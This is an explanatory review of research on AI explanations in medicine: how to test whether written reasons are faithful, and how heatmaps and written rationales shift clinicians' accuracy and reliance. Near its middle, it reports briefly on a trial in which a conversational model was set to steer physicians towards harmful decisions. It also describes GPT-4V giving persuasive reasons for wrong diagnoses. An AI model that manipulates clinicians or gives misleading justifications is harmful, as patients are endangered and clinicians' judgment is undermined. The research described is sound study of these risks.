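The most direct way to check a written reason is to change the fact it cites and see whether the prediction changes. For the notes model, the developer replaces "lives alone" with "lives with his daughter" and runs the prediction again. A drop from 34% to 33% would mean that living alone was not much of a reason, while a drop to 22% would mean that it was. Replacing a phrase is better than deleting it because the text still reads like a discharge summary. But each replacement adds new information, so she should try two or three.

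She also has to change every mention of the fact. A summary may include "lives alone" on the first page and "no carer at home" on the third, and a transformer can still use one if the other is removed. Many language models give varying answers to the same input, so she needs to run each version several times. If a model recommends admission in 12 of 20 runs before the edit and 11 of 20 after it, the difference is too small to show that the edit had an effect.

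Then she should change facts that the explanation did not cite, such as the patient's sex, the type of insurance or the referring doctor's opinion. Suppose the explanations for 50 summaries cite 100 facts, and 40 of them change the answer when she edits them. Suppose her other edits reveal 40 more facts that change the answer but that no explanation mentioned. Then 60% of the cited facts did not affect the answer when she changed them, and the explanations left out half of the 80 facts that did. A team that tested only the cited facts would miss those omissions.

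### Checking the cited facts against the record

A written reason can also be false about the patient. The note may say that his wife missed two appointments, or that he missed them in 2019. If the language model has to quote the passage it relies on, software can catch some of these errors by searching the record for the quotation. The search must allow for inexact matches, because Li and colleagues found that language models occasionally return quotations that differ from the original, and they had to write an algorithm to align the two. A person still has to check that the passage supports the claim.

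*From Documents to Spans* (2026) used an automated procedure to look for the evidence behind diagnosis codes in a large set of hospital records, and found none in the discharge summary for 20.6% of the code assignments. The evidence may have been in another document, the procedure may have missed it, or the code may have been wrong. Requiring a quotation for every code would push a language model to produce a poor one in such cases, so a system should be able to report that it found no evidence.

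A quotation that passes this check is accurate about the patient but may have had no effect on the prediction. It can still be useful, because a doctor who sees "missed two appointments" with a link to the nurse's note can read the note and decide what to do. The notes model could show its checked quotations under a heading such as "Relevant passages in the record". To present poor social support as the reason for the 34%, the team would need to show that the prediction changes when the information about social support is changed.

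## What explanations do to diagnostic accuracy

Radiologists who see a faithful heatmap beside the X-ray model's 91% score may diagnose no more accurately than those who see only the score. Researchers test this by comparing how often clinicians diagnose correctly with and without explanations, ideally separating cases where the AI was right from cases where it was wrong.

Explanations can raise clinicians' overall accuracy while making them much worse on the cases the model gets wrong. Suppose the X-ray model is right on 90 of 100 films. Without heatmaps, radiologists correctly diagnose 80% of those 90 films and 50% of the other ten. With heatmaps, they follow the model more often, and the figures become 90% and 20%. Their overall accuracy rises from 77% to 83%, but they now misdiagnose eight of the ten films where they most need their own judgment, up from five.

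### Heatmaps for deliberately biased models

*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, *JAMA*, 2023) tested whether heatmaps help clinicians notice a bad model. In the study, 457 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read case descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, each with a chest X-ray, and judged whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease was responsible.

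Some predictions came from a standard model and others from models the researchers had deliberately biased. One of these predicted pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older. Some clinicians saw only the predictions, and others also saw heatmaps. The biased models' heatmaps marked areas that had little to do with the diagnosis, which should have made the clinicians suspicious.

Without AI, the clinicians' accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points.

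| What clinicians saw | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model, prediction only | +2.9 | 0.5 to 5.2 |
| Standard model with heatmap | +4.4 | 2.0 to 6.9 |
| Biased model, prediction only | −11.3 | −15.5 to −7.2 |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 | −13.2 to −4.9 |

The heatmaps recovered only 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost because of the biased models (the table's figures are rounded). The confidence interval ran from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps may have helped somewhat or done slight harm, but even a gain of 7.2 points would fall well short of the full loss.

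About two-thirds of the clinicians didn't know that AI models could be systematically biased in this way. A clinician has to know this to recognise a heatmap over an irrelevant part of the film as a warning, and may otherwise assume that the model has found something too subtle for a human to see.

An easily understood explanation can also make wrong advice more harmful. In *How machine-learning recommendations influence clinician treatment selections* (2021), Jacobs, Pradier and colleagues asked 220 clinicians to choose antidepressants for fictional patients and compared their choices with those of an expert panel. Machine-learning recommendations didn't significantly improve the clinicians' choices overall. When a wrong recommendation came with a short, simple explanation, their choices were significantly worse than with no recommendation.

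### Right advice becomes easier to accept

Explanations look better in experiments where the AI is right. In *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (2023), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave physicians a diagnosis for each X-ray, with or without marks on the image. They told some physicians that the advice came from an AI and others that it came from a radiologist. Accuracy was highest when the images were marked and physicians were told the advice came from an AI, and physicians who weren't radiologists benefited most. But all the advice was correct, so the experiment couldn't show whether marks also make wrong advice more convincing.

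A later experiment that included wrong advice tested 220 American physicians on eight chest X-rays each. Of the physicians, 132 were radiologists and the rest worked in internal or emergency medicine. A simulated AI gave the right diagnosis for six of the X-rays and a wrong one for two. Some physicians saw a box around the region that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. The others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested condition, with a note that the AI had found the two images similar. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

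| AI's diagnosis | Box around the region | Similar example |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 92.8% | 85.3% |
| Wrong | 23.6% | 26.1% |

The box had a statistically significant advantage when the AI was right. Its small disadvantage when the AI was wrong was not significant, but only 429 readings had wrong advice, compared with 1,306 with right advice, so the experiment could easily have missed a real difference.

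Physicians also spent about four seconds less on the advice when it came with a box, whether the advice was right or wrong, and they came to agree with it faster. The box seems to have made them more willing to accept the advice without checking it, which helped when the AI was right but would be risky when it was wrong.

The type of explanation mattered much less than whether the AI was right. For one film showing a pneumothorax on the right side, 97% of physicians diagnosed it when the AI did, with either type of explanation. When the AI instead suggested pneumonia in the right lower lobe, only 27% of those shown a box and 26% of those shown an example diagnosed the pneumothorax.

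The box helped most on the film with a rib fracture. When the AI was right about the fracture, 64% of physicians shown a box gave the correct diagnosis, compared with 46% of those shown an example, which was a typical film of another patient's fracture. A small fracture is hard to find but fairly easy to confirm once a box marks it, and an example from another patient doesn't show where to look.

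These results probably make heatmaps look better than they are. Three radiologists prepared all the explanations by hand, so a box could mark the abnormality accurately whenever the diagnosis was right. Real heatmaps often miss the abnormality even when the prediction is correct. The experiment also had no group that saw the AI's diagnosis without an explanation, so it can show that a box is better than an example but not that either is better than no explanation.

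### Lay people gained more and lost more

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, did include a group without explanations. They asked 623 members of the public to tell melanomas from harmless moles in 12 photographs each, with and without AI. The AI was right on ten of the photographs and wrong on two. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence. Some people also saw a Grad-CAM heatmap, three similar images with the same diagnosis, or a few written reasons. (The figures come from the 2025 preprint. *Nature Medicine* published the final version in August 2026.)

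AI support raised the average accuracy from 69.7% to 75.8%. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heatmap | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The more a type of explanation helped when the AI was right, the more it hurt when the AI was wrong. Written reasons were the best type overall because the AI was right on five out of every six photographs. With a less accurate AI, they could have been the worst.

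Written reasons didn't produce a significantly larger gain or loss than the prediction alone. But the gap between the two columns was significantly larger with written reasons (34.5 points) than without an explanation (23.2 points, p = 0.03). The written reasons therefore seem to have made people follow the AI more, whether or not it was right.

Nearly all of the overall improvement came from harmless moles, which people mistook for cancer less often when they had the AI's help. Accuracy on these moles rose by 11.1 points. On melanomas it rose by only 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no change.

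GPT-4V, a language model that can process images, wrote the reasons, but a separate image model made the diagnosis. Xu and colleagues gave GPT-4V the diagnosis and asked it to explain why, so its reasons supported whatever diagnosis it received. When the image model mistook an unusual but benign mole for melanoma, one of GPT-4V's reasons was "The shape of one half does not match the other half." Many harmless moles are slightly asymmetrical, so a lay person looking at the photograph might well have agreed.

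Three dermatologists rated the quality of the explanations. When the AI was right, poorly rated written explanations still improved people's accuracy by about 11 points more than poorly rated heatmaps did, so people were apparently responding to something other than the quality of the written explanations. Xu and colleagues suggest that a heatmap leaves viewers to work out what it means, whereas a written explanation gives them a complete story and tells them which features to notice.

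### Did primary care physicians resist wrong advice?

Xu and colleagues also tested 153 primary care physicians, on a much harder task. The physicians looked at photographs of skin diseases and entered up to three possible diagnoses for each. The study focused on four conditions, including Lyme disease and a rare skin lymphoma, but also included 30 others. The AI was right on about 79% of the photographs.

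Without AI, the physicians' first diagnosis was correct 11.5% of the time. AI support raised this by an average of 21.5 percentage points. The gain was 25.8 points with the prediction alone, 21.6 with a heatmap, 21.0 with similar images and 17.7 with written reasons.

*The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an MIT news article by Zewe, reports that clinicians performed best with the prediction alone. They did, but the 8.1-point difference from written reasons wasn't statistically significant. Its confidence interval ran from a 20.7-point disadvantage for written reasons to a 4.4-point advantage. The experiment gives no sign that explanations improved the physicians' accuracy, but doesn't establish that they reduced it.

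When the AI was wrong, the physicians' accuracy hardly changed, whichever explanation they saw. Xu and colleagues conclude that physicians resist wrong advice because they can rely on their own expertise. In Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, Xu says that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence.

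This may be true, but the physicians' accuracy is weak evidence for it, because it started at only 11.5% and could not fall much. Each physician saw about 2.5 photographs that the AI got wrong. If these were as hard as the others, the 153 physicians together would have made about 44 correct diagnoses on them without the AI, or about 11 for each type of explanation. Losing all 44 would have lowered their accuracy on these photographs by only 11.5 points. The lay people started at about 70%, so wrong advice could lower their accuracy much more.

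Physicians also commonly defer to the AI in a way that doesn't change their accuracy, by replacing one wrong diagnosis with another. Suppose a patient has Lyme disease, the physician types "psoriasis", and the AI wrongly suggests pityriasis rosea. If she changes her answer to match, she has followed wrong advice, but her score stays at zero.

Xu and colleagues call participants "deferential" if they answered correctly only when the AI was right. After adjustment for experience and other factors, physicians were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be deferential than 320 medical students who did the same task.

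But people can be labeled deferential without deferring to the AI. A physician who is right 11.5% of the time has a 78% chance of missing two photographs in a row and a 69% chance of missing three. Most of the physicians would therefore count as deferential even if they had ignored the AI whenever it was wrong. This could also explain why the deferential participants had lower unaided accuracy, which Xu and colleagues take as a sign that the people who most need help are the easiest to mislead. Less skilled people will miss more of those photographs whether or not they listen to the AI.

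The written reasons did have one apparent benefit for the physicians. With them, more confident physicians tended to be more accurate (a correlation of 0.49), whereas without AI, confidence and accuracy were almost unrelated (0.08). Physicians whose confidence tracks their accuracy can better judge when to refer a patient to a dermatologist.

### Step-by-step reasoning for radiologists

Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, measured resistance more directly by recording how often radiologists' final diagnoses matched the AI's wrong ones. Each of the 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*'s Image Challenge. For each case, they saw a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, then typed a diagnosis without seeing any options.

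One group worked without AI. The other three received advice from GPT-4 in different formats:

- a single diagnosis with little or no explanation
- five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood, each with a short justification
- step-by-step reasoning that led to one diagnosis

The table compares GPT-4's accuracy with the change in the radiologists' accuracy, in percentage points above the group without AI.

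| Advice | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single diagnosis | 75% | 5.0 | −1.8 to 11.8 |
| Five diagnoses | 65% (first), 80% (any) | 2.5 | −4.0 to 9.0 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 12.2 | 5.3 to 19.2 |

Radiologists who saw the reasoning were also 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw a single diagnosis. This is the fairer test of the explanation, since both groups had AI. The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.04), but only at the 10% level after Spitzer and colleagues controlled for the radiologists' experience and other characteristics.

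Part of the advantage probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step changed its diagnoses as well as its explanations, and it got 16 of the 20 cases right instead of 15. If radiologists had copied the AI's diagnoses, that one extra correct case would have raised their accuracy by 5 percentage points.

Spitzer and colleagues tried in two ways to separate the effect of the explanation from the effect of correct advice. When they used only cases where GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were right in every format or wrong in every format, step-by-step reasoning no longer had a significant effect. But this left fewer cases to compare and excluded those where AI support made more difference. In a regression on all the cases that adjusted for whether the advice was correct, step-by-step reasoning still had a significant advantage over a single diagnosis. So the explanation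 itself may have helped, but the study can't establish how much.

They think the step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists recognise when GPT-4 was wrong. Radiologists did reject wrong diagnoses more often with the reasoning than with a list of five diagnoses, but not noticeably more often than with a single diagnosis and hardly any explanation. When GPT-4's first diagnosis was wrong, radiologists who saw the reasoning still gave that diagnosis as their answer 30% of the time. Those who saw five diagnoses did so 63% to 80% of the time, depending on whether the explanation was correct, and those who saw a single diagnosis with hardly any explanation did so 25% to 31% of the time.

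GPT-4's reasoning may have helped more when its diagnosis was right. Radiologists accepted 91% to 94% of right diagnoses with reasoning, compared with 81% to 90% of those without it. The highest rate, 94%, was for right diagnoses with incorrect reasoning. Whether the reasoning was correct generally made little difference to how often radiologists accepted a diagnosis.

All these figures for wrong advice depend on very few cases, because GPT-4 was wrong on five cases when it gave a single diagnosis, seven when it gave a list (judged by its first suggestion) and four when it gave its reasoning. The cases it got wrong also differed between formats, and some wrong diagnoses are more tempting than others.

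The poor result for the list is surprising, since doctors often work through a list of possible diagnoses to avoid settling on one too early. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five options can look like a complete list, so people stop thinking of others. They cite older research in which people who saw a diagram of possible faults underestimated the likelihood of causes it left out.

GPT-4 alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists, including those who saw its advice. On average, the radiologists would have scored higher by copying its answers, at least on these cases. GPT-4 is now an old model, and newer ones may be more accurate.

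### Explanations for specialists

Specialists can check an explanation against more knowledge, but they also have less to gain from it. In *Evaluating the clinical utility of artificial intelligence assistance and its explanation on the glioma grading task*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues tested 35 neurosurgeons on grading gliomas, a type of brain tumour, from MRI scans. The neurosurgeons' accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heatmap. The prediction made a significant difference, but adding the heatmap didn't.

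Jin and colleagues found that the neurosurgeons improved mainly because their decisions moved closer to the AI's. Because of the "interpretability gap", the heatmaps did little to help the neurosurgeons judge whether a particular prediction was wrong.

Explanations that describe recognisable features have done slightly better. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* compares 76 dermatologists' diagnoses when they used an AI with and without explanations. Their balanced accuracy (the average of their accuracy on melanomas and their accuracy on harmless moles) was 79.9% with the prediction alone and 82.7% with the explanation, a significant difference (p = 0.013).

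Of the 76 dermatologists, 34 improved with the explanations, 22 stayed the same and 20 got worse. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, since a person's score varies from one set of images to the next. But a hospital shouldn't assume that an average gain of 2.8 points applies to everyone on its staff.

An earlier study, *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, found that dermatologists were more confident in their diagnoses and trusted the AI more when it gave explanations. Xu and colleagues cite it as an experiment in which the type of support made no significant difference to accuracy. Measuring only confidence would therefore have made the explanations look much better.

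### Seeing the AI's answer first

In most hospitals, the clinician probably sees the AI's output before reaching a diagnosis. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned half of the conditions in their experiment to this order. In the other half, participants gave their own diagnosis first, then saw the AI's and could change their answer. To keep the effort equal, those who saw the AI's diagnosis first also answered twice, the second time with its advice hidden.

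Accuracy on the second answer was about the same in both orders, for lay people and physicians. The evidence that seeing the AI first does harm comes from the share of participants labelled deferential. Among lay people, this share was 8.4 percentage points higher on average when the AI came first, which wasn't statistically significant. The largest increase among physicians was 19.0 points, for those who saw written reasons. But the 153 physicians were split across eight conditions of about 19 people each, so an increase of 19 points is only three or four physicians. The label is also flawed, as described earlier, because a physician can receive it through lack of skill.

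Xu and colleagues recommend that clinicians commit to a diagnosis before seeing the AI's. Spitzer and colleagues lean towards showing the AI's diagnosis first, citing a randomised trial of general practitioners in which diagnostic suggestions improved accuracy when they came before the doctors had formed a hypothesis but had little effect when they came afterwards.

The two positions are compatible if early advice has more influence, whether it is right or wrong. The best order then depends on which mistakes a hospital most wants to prevent. Early suggestions may be better for rare diseases that a doctor might never think of, because she can still investigate them. For the X-ray model, a radiologist who records her own reading first is more likely to keep an independent opinion, and the hospital can later check how often the AI led her to change a correct reading to a wrong one.

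### Why the results differ

Much of the apparent conflict between these experiments disappears if explanations mostly affect how readily people accept advice and do less to help them judge it. The main result then depends on how often the AI is right, which the researchers usually decide when they choose the cases. The simulated AI was right on 75% of the chest X-rays, and the melanoma model was right on 83% of the photographs. Gaube and colleagues used advice that was always right, so anything that encouraged physicians to accept it would look beneficial.

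The step-by-step reasoning is the main possible exception, because radiologists accepted more correct diagnoses when they saw it, without accepting more wrong ones. Heatmaps for the biased models may be another, since accuracy was slightly higher with them in both conditions. Neither result is strong enough to show that explanations help people tell right advice from wrong.

How much accuracy can change depends on the task. The neurosurgeons were already right four times out of five, so explanations could improve their accuracy only a little. The primary care physicians were wrong nearly nine times out of ten, so good advice could raise their accuracy a lot and bad advice could hardly lower it. Differences in results between "experts" and "lay people" on such different tasks are therefore partly due to the tasks.

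Some claims are also easier to check than others. A physician can look inside a box marked on an image and see whether a rib is broken. Few lay people can tell whether a mole's border is irregular enough to suggest cancer, so a written explanation that cites the border is hard for them to reject.

The effect of explanations also depends on expertise. In the experiment with 220 physicians, when the AI's advice was correct, boxes improved accuracy among non-radiologists only if the reported confidence was high, and among radiologists only if it was low. Non-radiologists may have needed both a marked region and high confidence before they would accept a diagnosis. Radiologists may have accepted high-confidence advice even without a box, and used the box only when low confidence led them to look for themselves. The researchers also drew more precise boxes for high-confidence predictions, which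 makes the result harder to interpret.

Most of these explanations were brief and fixed, and they weren't designed to mislead. A conversational model can respond to a doctor's objections and keep arguing. In a trial reported in October 2026, researchers set such a model to steer 225 physicians towards harmful decisions, and the share of harmful decisions rose from 2% to 49%. Ordinary clinical products aren't designed to do this, so the figure doesn't estimate their error rate. But the result means a hospital can't rely on its physicians' expertise to protect patients from a persuasive system that is wrong.

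## What explanations do to trust and reliance

Developers often evaluate an explanation by asking clinicians what they think of it. In *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a written report based on SHAP values increased their trust in a heart-rhythm model, and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The survey included no diagnostic tasks using the system. Studies that also record clinicians' actions have often found that trust and confidence change without a matching change in behaviour.

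### Accepting more of the advice

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025), published in *npj Digital Medicine*, tested 63 surgeons and physicians who had ordered blood products before operations. They made a decision about each fictional patient, saw a model's recommendation, and decided again. The recommendation came alone, with a SHAP chart, or with a SHAP chart and a clinical interpretation of it. The researchers measured acceptance by weight of advice, which is how far a clinician moves from her first estimate toward the model's, as a fraction of the gap between the two.

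| Average score | Recommendation only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | about 0.5 | about 0.6 | about 0.7 |
| Trust | about 26 | about 29 | about 31 |
| Usability (out of 100) | 60.3 | 68.5 | 72.7 |

Weight of advice rose most among senior staff, from 0.34 with the recommendation alone to 0.73 with the clinical interpretation. Across the whole group, clinicians who gave higher trust and usability scores also tended to accept more of the advice. In surgical departments, though, trust rose about as much as elsewhere, from 25.1 to 30.9, while weight of advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

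Accepting more advice is an improvement only if the advice is right. Suppose a doctor would order two units of blood and the model recommends six. With a weight of advice of 0.5, she orders four units. If an explanation raises the weight to 0.7, she orders nearly five, which is better if the patient needs six but worse if he needs two. The study's summary lists acceptance, trust, satisfaction and usability as outcomes but doesn't report separate results for right and wrong advice, so we can't tell from it whether the extra acceptance would help patients.

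Some of the improvement may also come from the format. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested SHAP and a simpler attribution method on members of the public and medical students. Participants said they understood the simpler method better and trusted it more, but this seems to be mainly because they preferred text to charts.

### Prescribing in intensive care

Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* that explanations did not increase the influence of the AI's advice. They asked 86 intensive-care doctors to prescribe fluid and a vasopressor (a drug that raises blood pressure) for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, a doctor saw either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, an AI's recommended doses, or the AI's doses with a list of the inputs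 that mattered most.

When doctors saw the AI's recommended doses, their fluid prescriptions differed by an average of 90 ml an hour from those of doctors without advice. When they also saw an explanation, the difference was 85 ml an hour. Vasopressor doses changed by the same amount with or without the explanation. Nobody knows the best doses for a patient with sepsis, so the experiment can't show whether these changes were improvements.

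Afterwards, the doctors rated the usefulness of the explanations at about 2 out of 5. Their ratings didn't predict how close their prescriptions had been to the AI's doses, and Nagendran and colleagues concluded that self-reports may be a poor way to evaluate explanations. The study's measure of influence is also imperfect, because the doctors didn't record a dose before seeing the AI's advice. A doctor who would have chosen nearly the same dose anyway looks as though she followed it.

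The explanations may have had so little effect for several reasons. The advice alone may already have persuaded every doctor who was open to persuasion, or the doctors may have stopped reading the explanations after a few cases. Some doctors also said that the listed inputs made no physiological sense.

### Unsafe advice in a simulated ward

The same research group later tested 38 physicians in a simulated intensive-care unit, with a mannequin as the patient and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician treated six patients and chose doses before and after seeing a recommendation. The researchers had made up the recommendations, of which four were safe and two were unsafe (an extreme overdose or underdose).

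*Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports that physicians would have stopped 83% of the unsafe recommendations if a machine had been about to carry them out. The 92% in the abstract also includes cases in which the physician asked for a senior opinion. Of the 76 unsafe recommendations, about 13 would have gone ahead, including about six without a request for a senior opinion. The physicians would also have stopped 29% of the safe recommendations.

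These figures are probably better than a hospital should expect, since an extreme dose is easier to notice than a slightly wrong one. The physicians also had no other patients to care for and no time pressure. For one of the two unsafe recommendations, the nurse then made up to three scripted attempts to change the physician's mind. Two junior physicians who had decided to stop the recommendation ended up allowing it.

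Every recommendation came with four explanations: the most influential training cases, the five most important inputs, the predicted change in mortality, and how much better the recommended dose was than the alternatives. All the physicians saw these explanations, so the experiment can't show whether they helped physicians catch unsafe advice. The physicians also wore eye-tracking glasses, which gave usable data for 19 of them. In *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024) used the data to see whether physicians looked at the explanations when the advice was unsafe.

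They looked at the AI screen more often when the advice was unsafe, with an average of 962 fixations (moments when the eyes rest on one spot) compared with 704 when it was safe. Most of the increase came from looking at the recommendation itself. They fixated on each explanation an average of 94 times when the advice was unsafe and 75 times when it was safe, which wasn't a significant difference. The researchers saw no sign that explanations had protected anyone from bad advice, but they acknowledge that the study was too small to tell whether the 25% increase in fixations on explanations was real.

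Physicians rated the usefulness of the explanations overall at an average of 3.2 out of 4, but their ratings of each type were unrelated to how often they had looked at it. They rated the training cases lowest, at 1.4, yet these drew the most attention for the space they took up, perhaps because they were hard to understand. Eye movements are more objective than a questionnaire, but they don't measure reliance, since a physician may look longer at a confusing chart than at a clear one.

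### When clinicians knew what helped them

Clinicians' opinions matched their results better in *The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025). Nine sonographers and an obstetric registrar estimated the ages of fetuses from 65 ultrasound images of their heads, without the measurements they would normally use. They did this alone, then with a model's estimate, and finally with an explanation as well. The explanation highlighted parts of the image and showed similar-looking parts of training images of fetuses whose ages were known.

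Participants' average error fell from 23.5 days when they worked alone to 15.7 days when they saw the model's estimate, and to 14.3 days when they also saw an explanation. The further improvement with the explanation wasn't statistically significant. The model's average error was 9.4 days, so on average the participants would have done better by copying its estimates.

With the explanations, error fell for six participants, by up to 7.1 days, and rose for four, by up to 4.6 days. Participants who said the explanations had helped them tended to improve more (a correlation of 0.74), but the participant whose error rose the most wrote that it was interesting to see how the AI had reached its conclusion. Age, experience and earlier opinions of AI didn't predict who would benefit, so a hospital couldn't have used them to decide who should see explanations.

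This result doesn't necessarily contradict the intensive-care studies. Nicolson and colleagues compared the ratings with whether people became more accurate, whereas the intensive-care studies compared them with how closely doctors followed the advice and where they looked. An explanation that helps a clinician reject a bad estimate is useful, even though it makes her follow the advice less. The ultrasound study was also very small, and participants always saw the explanations last, so some of the improvement may be due to practice.

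The participants' confidence rose slightly when they saw the explanations, but their trust in the model didn't, and if anything it fell. The explanations had no significant effect on how much participants relied on the model. When their reliance was inappropriate, they were about twice as likely to ignore a model estimate that was better than their own as to follow one that was worse. More trust would probably have helped these participants, but it would be dangerous with a less accurate model.

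### More confidence, same accuracy

In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, Chanda, Hauser and colleagues asked 116 clinicians to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles with an AI's diagnosis, and later with explanations too. The explanations named features that dermatologists recognise and marked them on the image. Adding the explanations raised clinicians' confidence in their own diagnoses by 12% and their trust in the AI's by 18%, but their balanced accuracy didn't change significantly, going from 72.3% to 73.2%.

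Clinicians agreed with the AI slightly more often when its diagnoses came with explanations (79.5% of the time, compared with 77.1% without them). When the AI was wrong, agreement rose from 63.0% to 67.9%. This increase wasn't statistically significant, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 1.2 percentage points to a rise of 10.9, so the explanations may have made wrong diagnoses considerably more persuasive.

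In the phase with explanations, the AI also displayed how certain it was. This had no effect on trust, which averaged 6.95 when the AI was certain and 6.96 when it wasn't. For melanomas, clinicians trusted the AI a little more when its reasons overlapped with their own (a correlation of 0.23). This suggests they were partly judging the AI by how plausible its reasons seemed.

An explanation that matches a clinician's own reasoning may also discourage further thought. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals*, Wysocki, Davies and colleagues (2023) asked 23 health professionals whether to admit or discharge ten invented patients who had both cancer and COVID-19. A tool gave a recommendation and a severity score for the first five patients, and added a SHAP chart and a plot of earlier patients for the other five. The additions didn't significantly change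 participants' trust or satisfaction.

The explanations did seem to affect how quickly participants made decisions. When participants agreed with the tool, the median decision took 38 seconds with the explanation and 48 without it. When they disagreed, it took 84 seconds with the explanation and 61 without, although this difference wasn't significant. Wysocki and colleagues see a risk of confirmation bias, because an explanation may reassure people who already agree with the tool. But the explained cases came last, so practice may have contributed to the faster agreement. The study also recorded participants' decisions only after they had seen the recommendation, so a quick agreement could mean that the tool had confirmed their opinion or that they had just accepted its advice.

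For two of the patients, the tool wrongly recommended discharge. It considers only how severe the COVID-19 is, and these patients needed admission because of complications of their cancer treatment. Among participants, 65% followed the wrong recommendation that came without an explanation, and 48% followed the one that came with an explanation. Each condition had only one of these patients, so the difference may be due to the patients rather than the explanation. A SHAP chart is a poor safeguard against such mistakes because it ranks the inputs the model uses and can't show a danger that the model doesn't consider.

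### Shuffled explanations

False explanations can do harm only if clinicians pay attention to them. In *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, He, Ying and colleagues (2026) tested how explanations affect clinicians, using a model that recommends insulin doses. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases. Their doses differed from an expert panel's by an average of 1.14 units when they worked alone, 1.01 when they saw the model's dose and 0.89 when they also saw an explanation. The further reduction with the explanation wasn't statistically significant. Their average confidence was 7.18 out of 10 alone, 7.79 with the model's dose and 8.49 with the explanation as well.

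For ten cases, the researchers replaced the explanation with a false one by shuffling the features and their contributions, without telling the clinicians. The benefit of the explanations shrank and in some cases turned into harm, especially for junior clinicians. The clinicians must therefore have been paying some attention to the content of the explanations. By contrast, in an experiment outside medicine cited in the 2023 prescribing study, good and poor explanations influenced people equally.

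The benefit score combined the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence, so it doesn't measure how much worse the doses became. Some of the drop may have been desirable, because a clinician who sees a nonsensical explanation should become less confident.

The explanations that He and colleagues treated as correct were not necessarily faithful either. The team had worked with three specialists to adjust the explanation algorithm to agree with medical knowledge, for example by penalising explanations in which rising blood glucose led to a lower insulin dose. Without these adjustments, SHAP and integrated gradients both ranked previous insulin doses as crucial and, for some types of insulin, gave blood glucose little importance. The researchers took this as a sign that the methods needed improvement, but the rankings may have reflected how the model actually works. If the model did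 sometimes lower the dose because glucose had risen, the adjusted explanation could give clinicians a sensible reason for a dangerous recommendation.

### Why counting studies is misleading

In *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of imaging models. For each outcome, they counted how many studies found a positive effect, out of those that measured it directly.

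| Outcome | Studies that measured it | Positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 33 | 25 |
| Trust | 33 | 24 |
| Clinical decisions | 34 | 23 |
| Usefulness in practice | 22 | 20 |
| Safety when the AI is wrong | 6 | 2 |

These counts make explanations look better than the evidence justifies. A study of five clinicians counts as much as a study of 50, and 33 of the 51 studies had ten clinicians or fewer. Only eight had a low risk of bias. A rise in trust also counts as positive, whether or not the trust was warranted. Six studies directly tested safety, for example by including wrong predictions, and two of those found that explanations made things worse.

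Some of the better decisions were also due to the AI's predictions rather than the explanations. Ud Din and colleagues cite the neurosurgeons' improvement at grading brain tumours as an example of a positive effect on decisions, but most of that improvement came from the prediction alone. A fair count would include only studies that compared the same prediction with and without an explanation.

The eight studies with a low risk of bias are less encouraging. In one, 45 emergency physicians used an AI with Grad-CAM heatmaps during real shifts and didn't change their diagnoses. In another, giving 28 clinicians more detailed explanations of breast-cancer predictions reduced their accuracy and understanding without changing their trust. In a third, 27 ophthalmologists often overestimated how well they understood the explanations. Several of the more favourable studies mainly measured clinicians'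 opinions.

The review is more positive about explanations based on examples, such as similar cases or altered images that would change the prediction. In the best study supporting them, 118 participants trusted altered images more than heatmaps, but the participants weren't clinical experts. The other support comes mostly from small studies, including two, with 10 and 16 clinicians, in which the explanations were designed to make people compare alternatives. Example-based explanations seem worth testing further, though in the experiment on moles by Xu and colleagues, similar images made lay people follow wrong advice more often.

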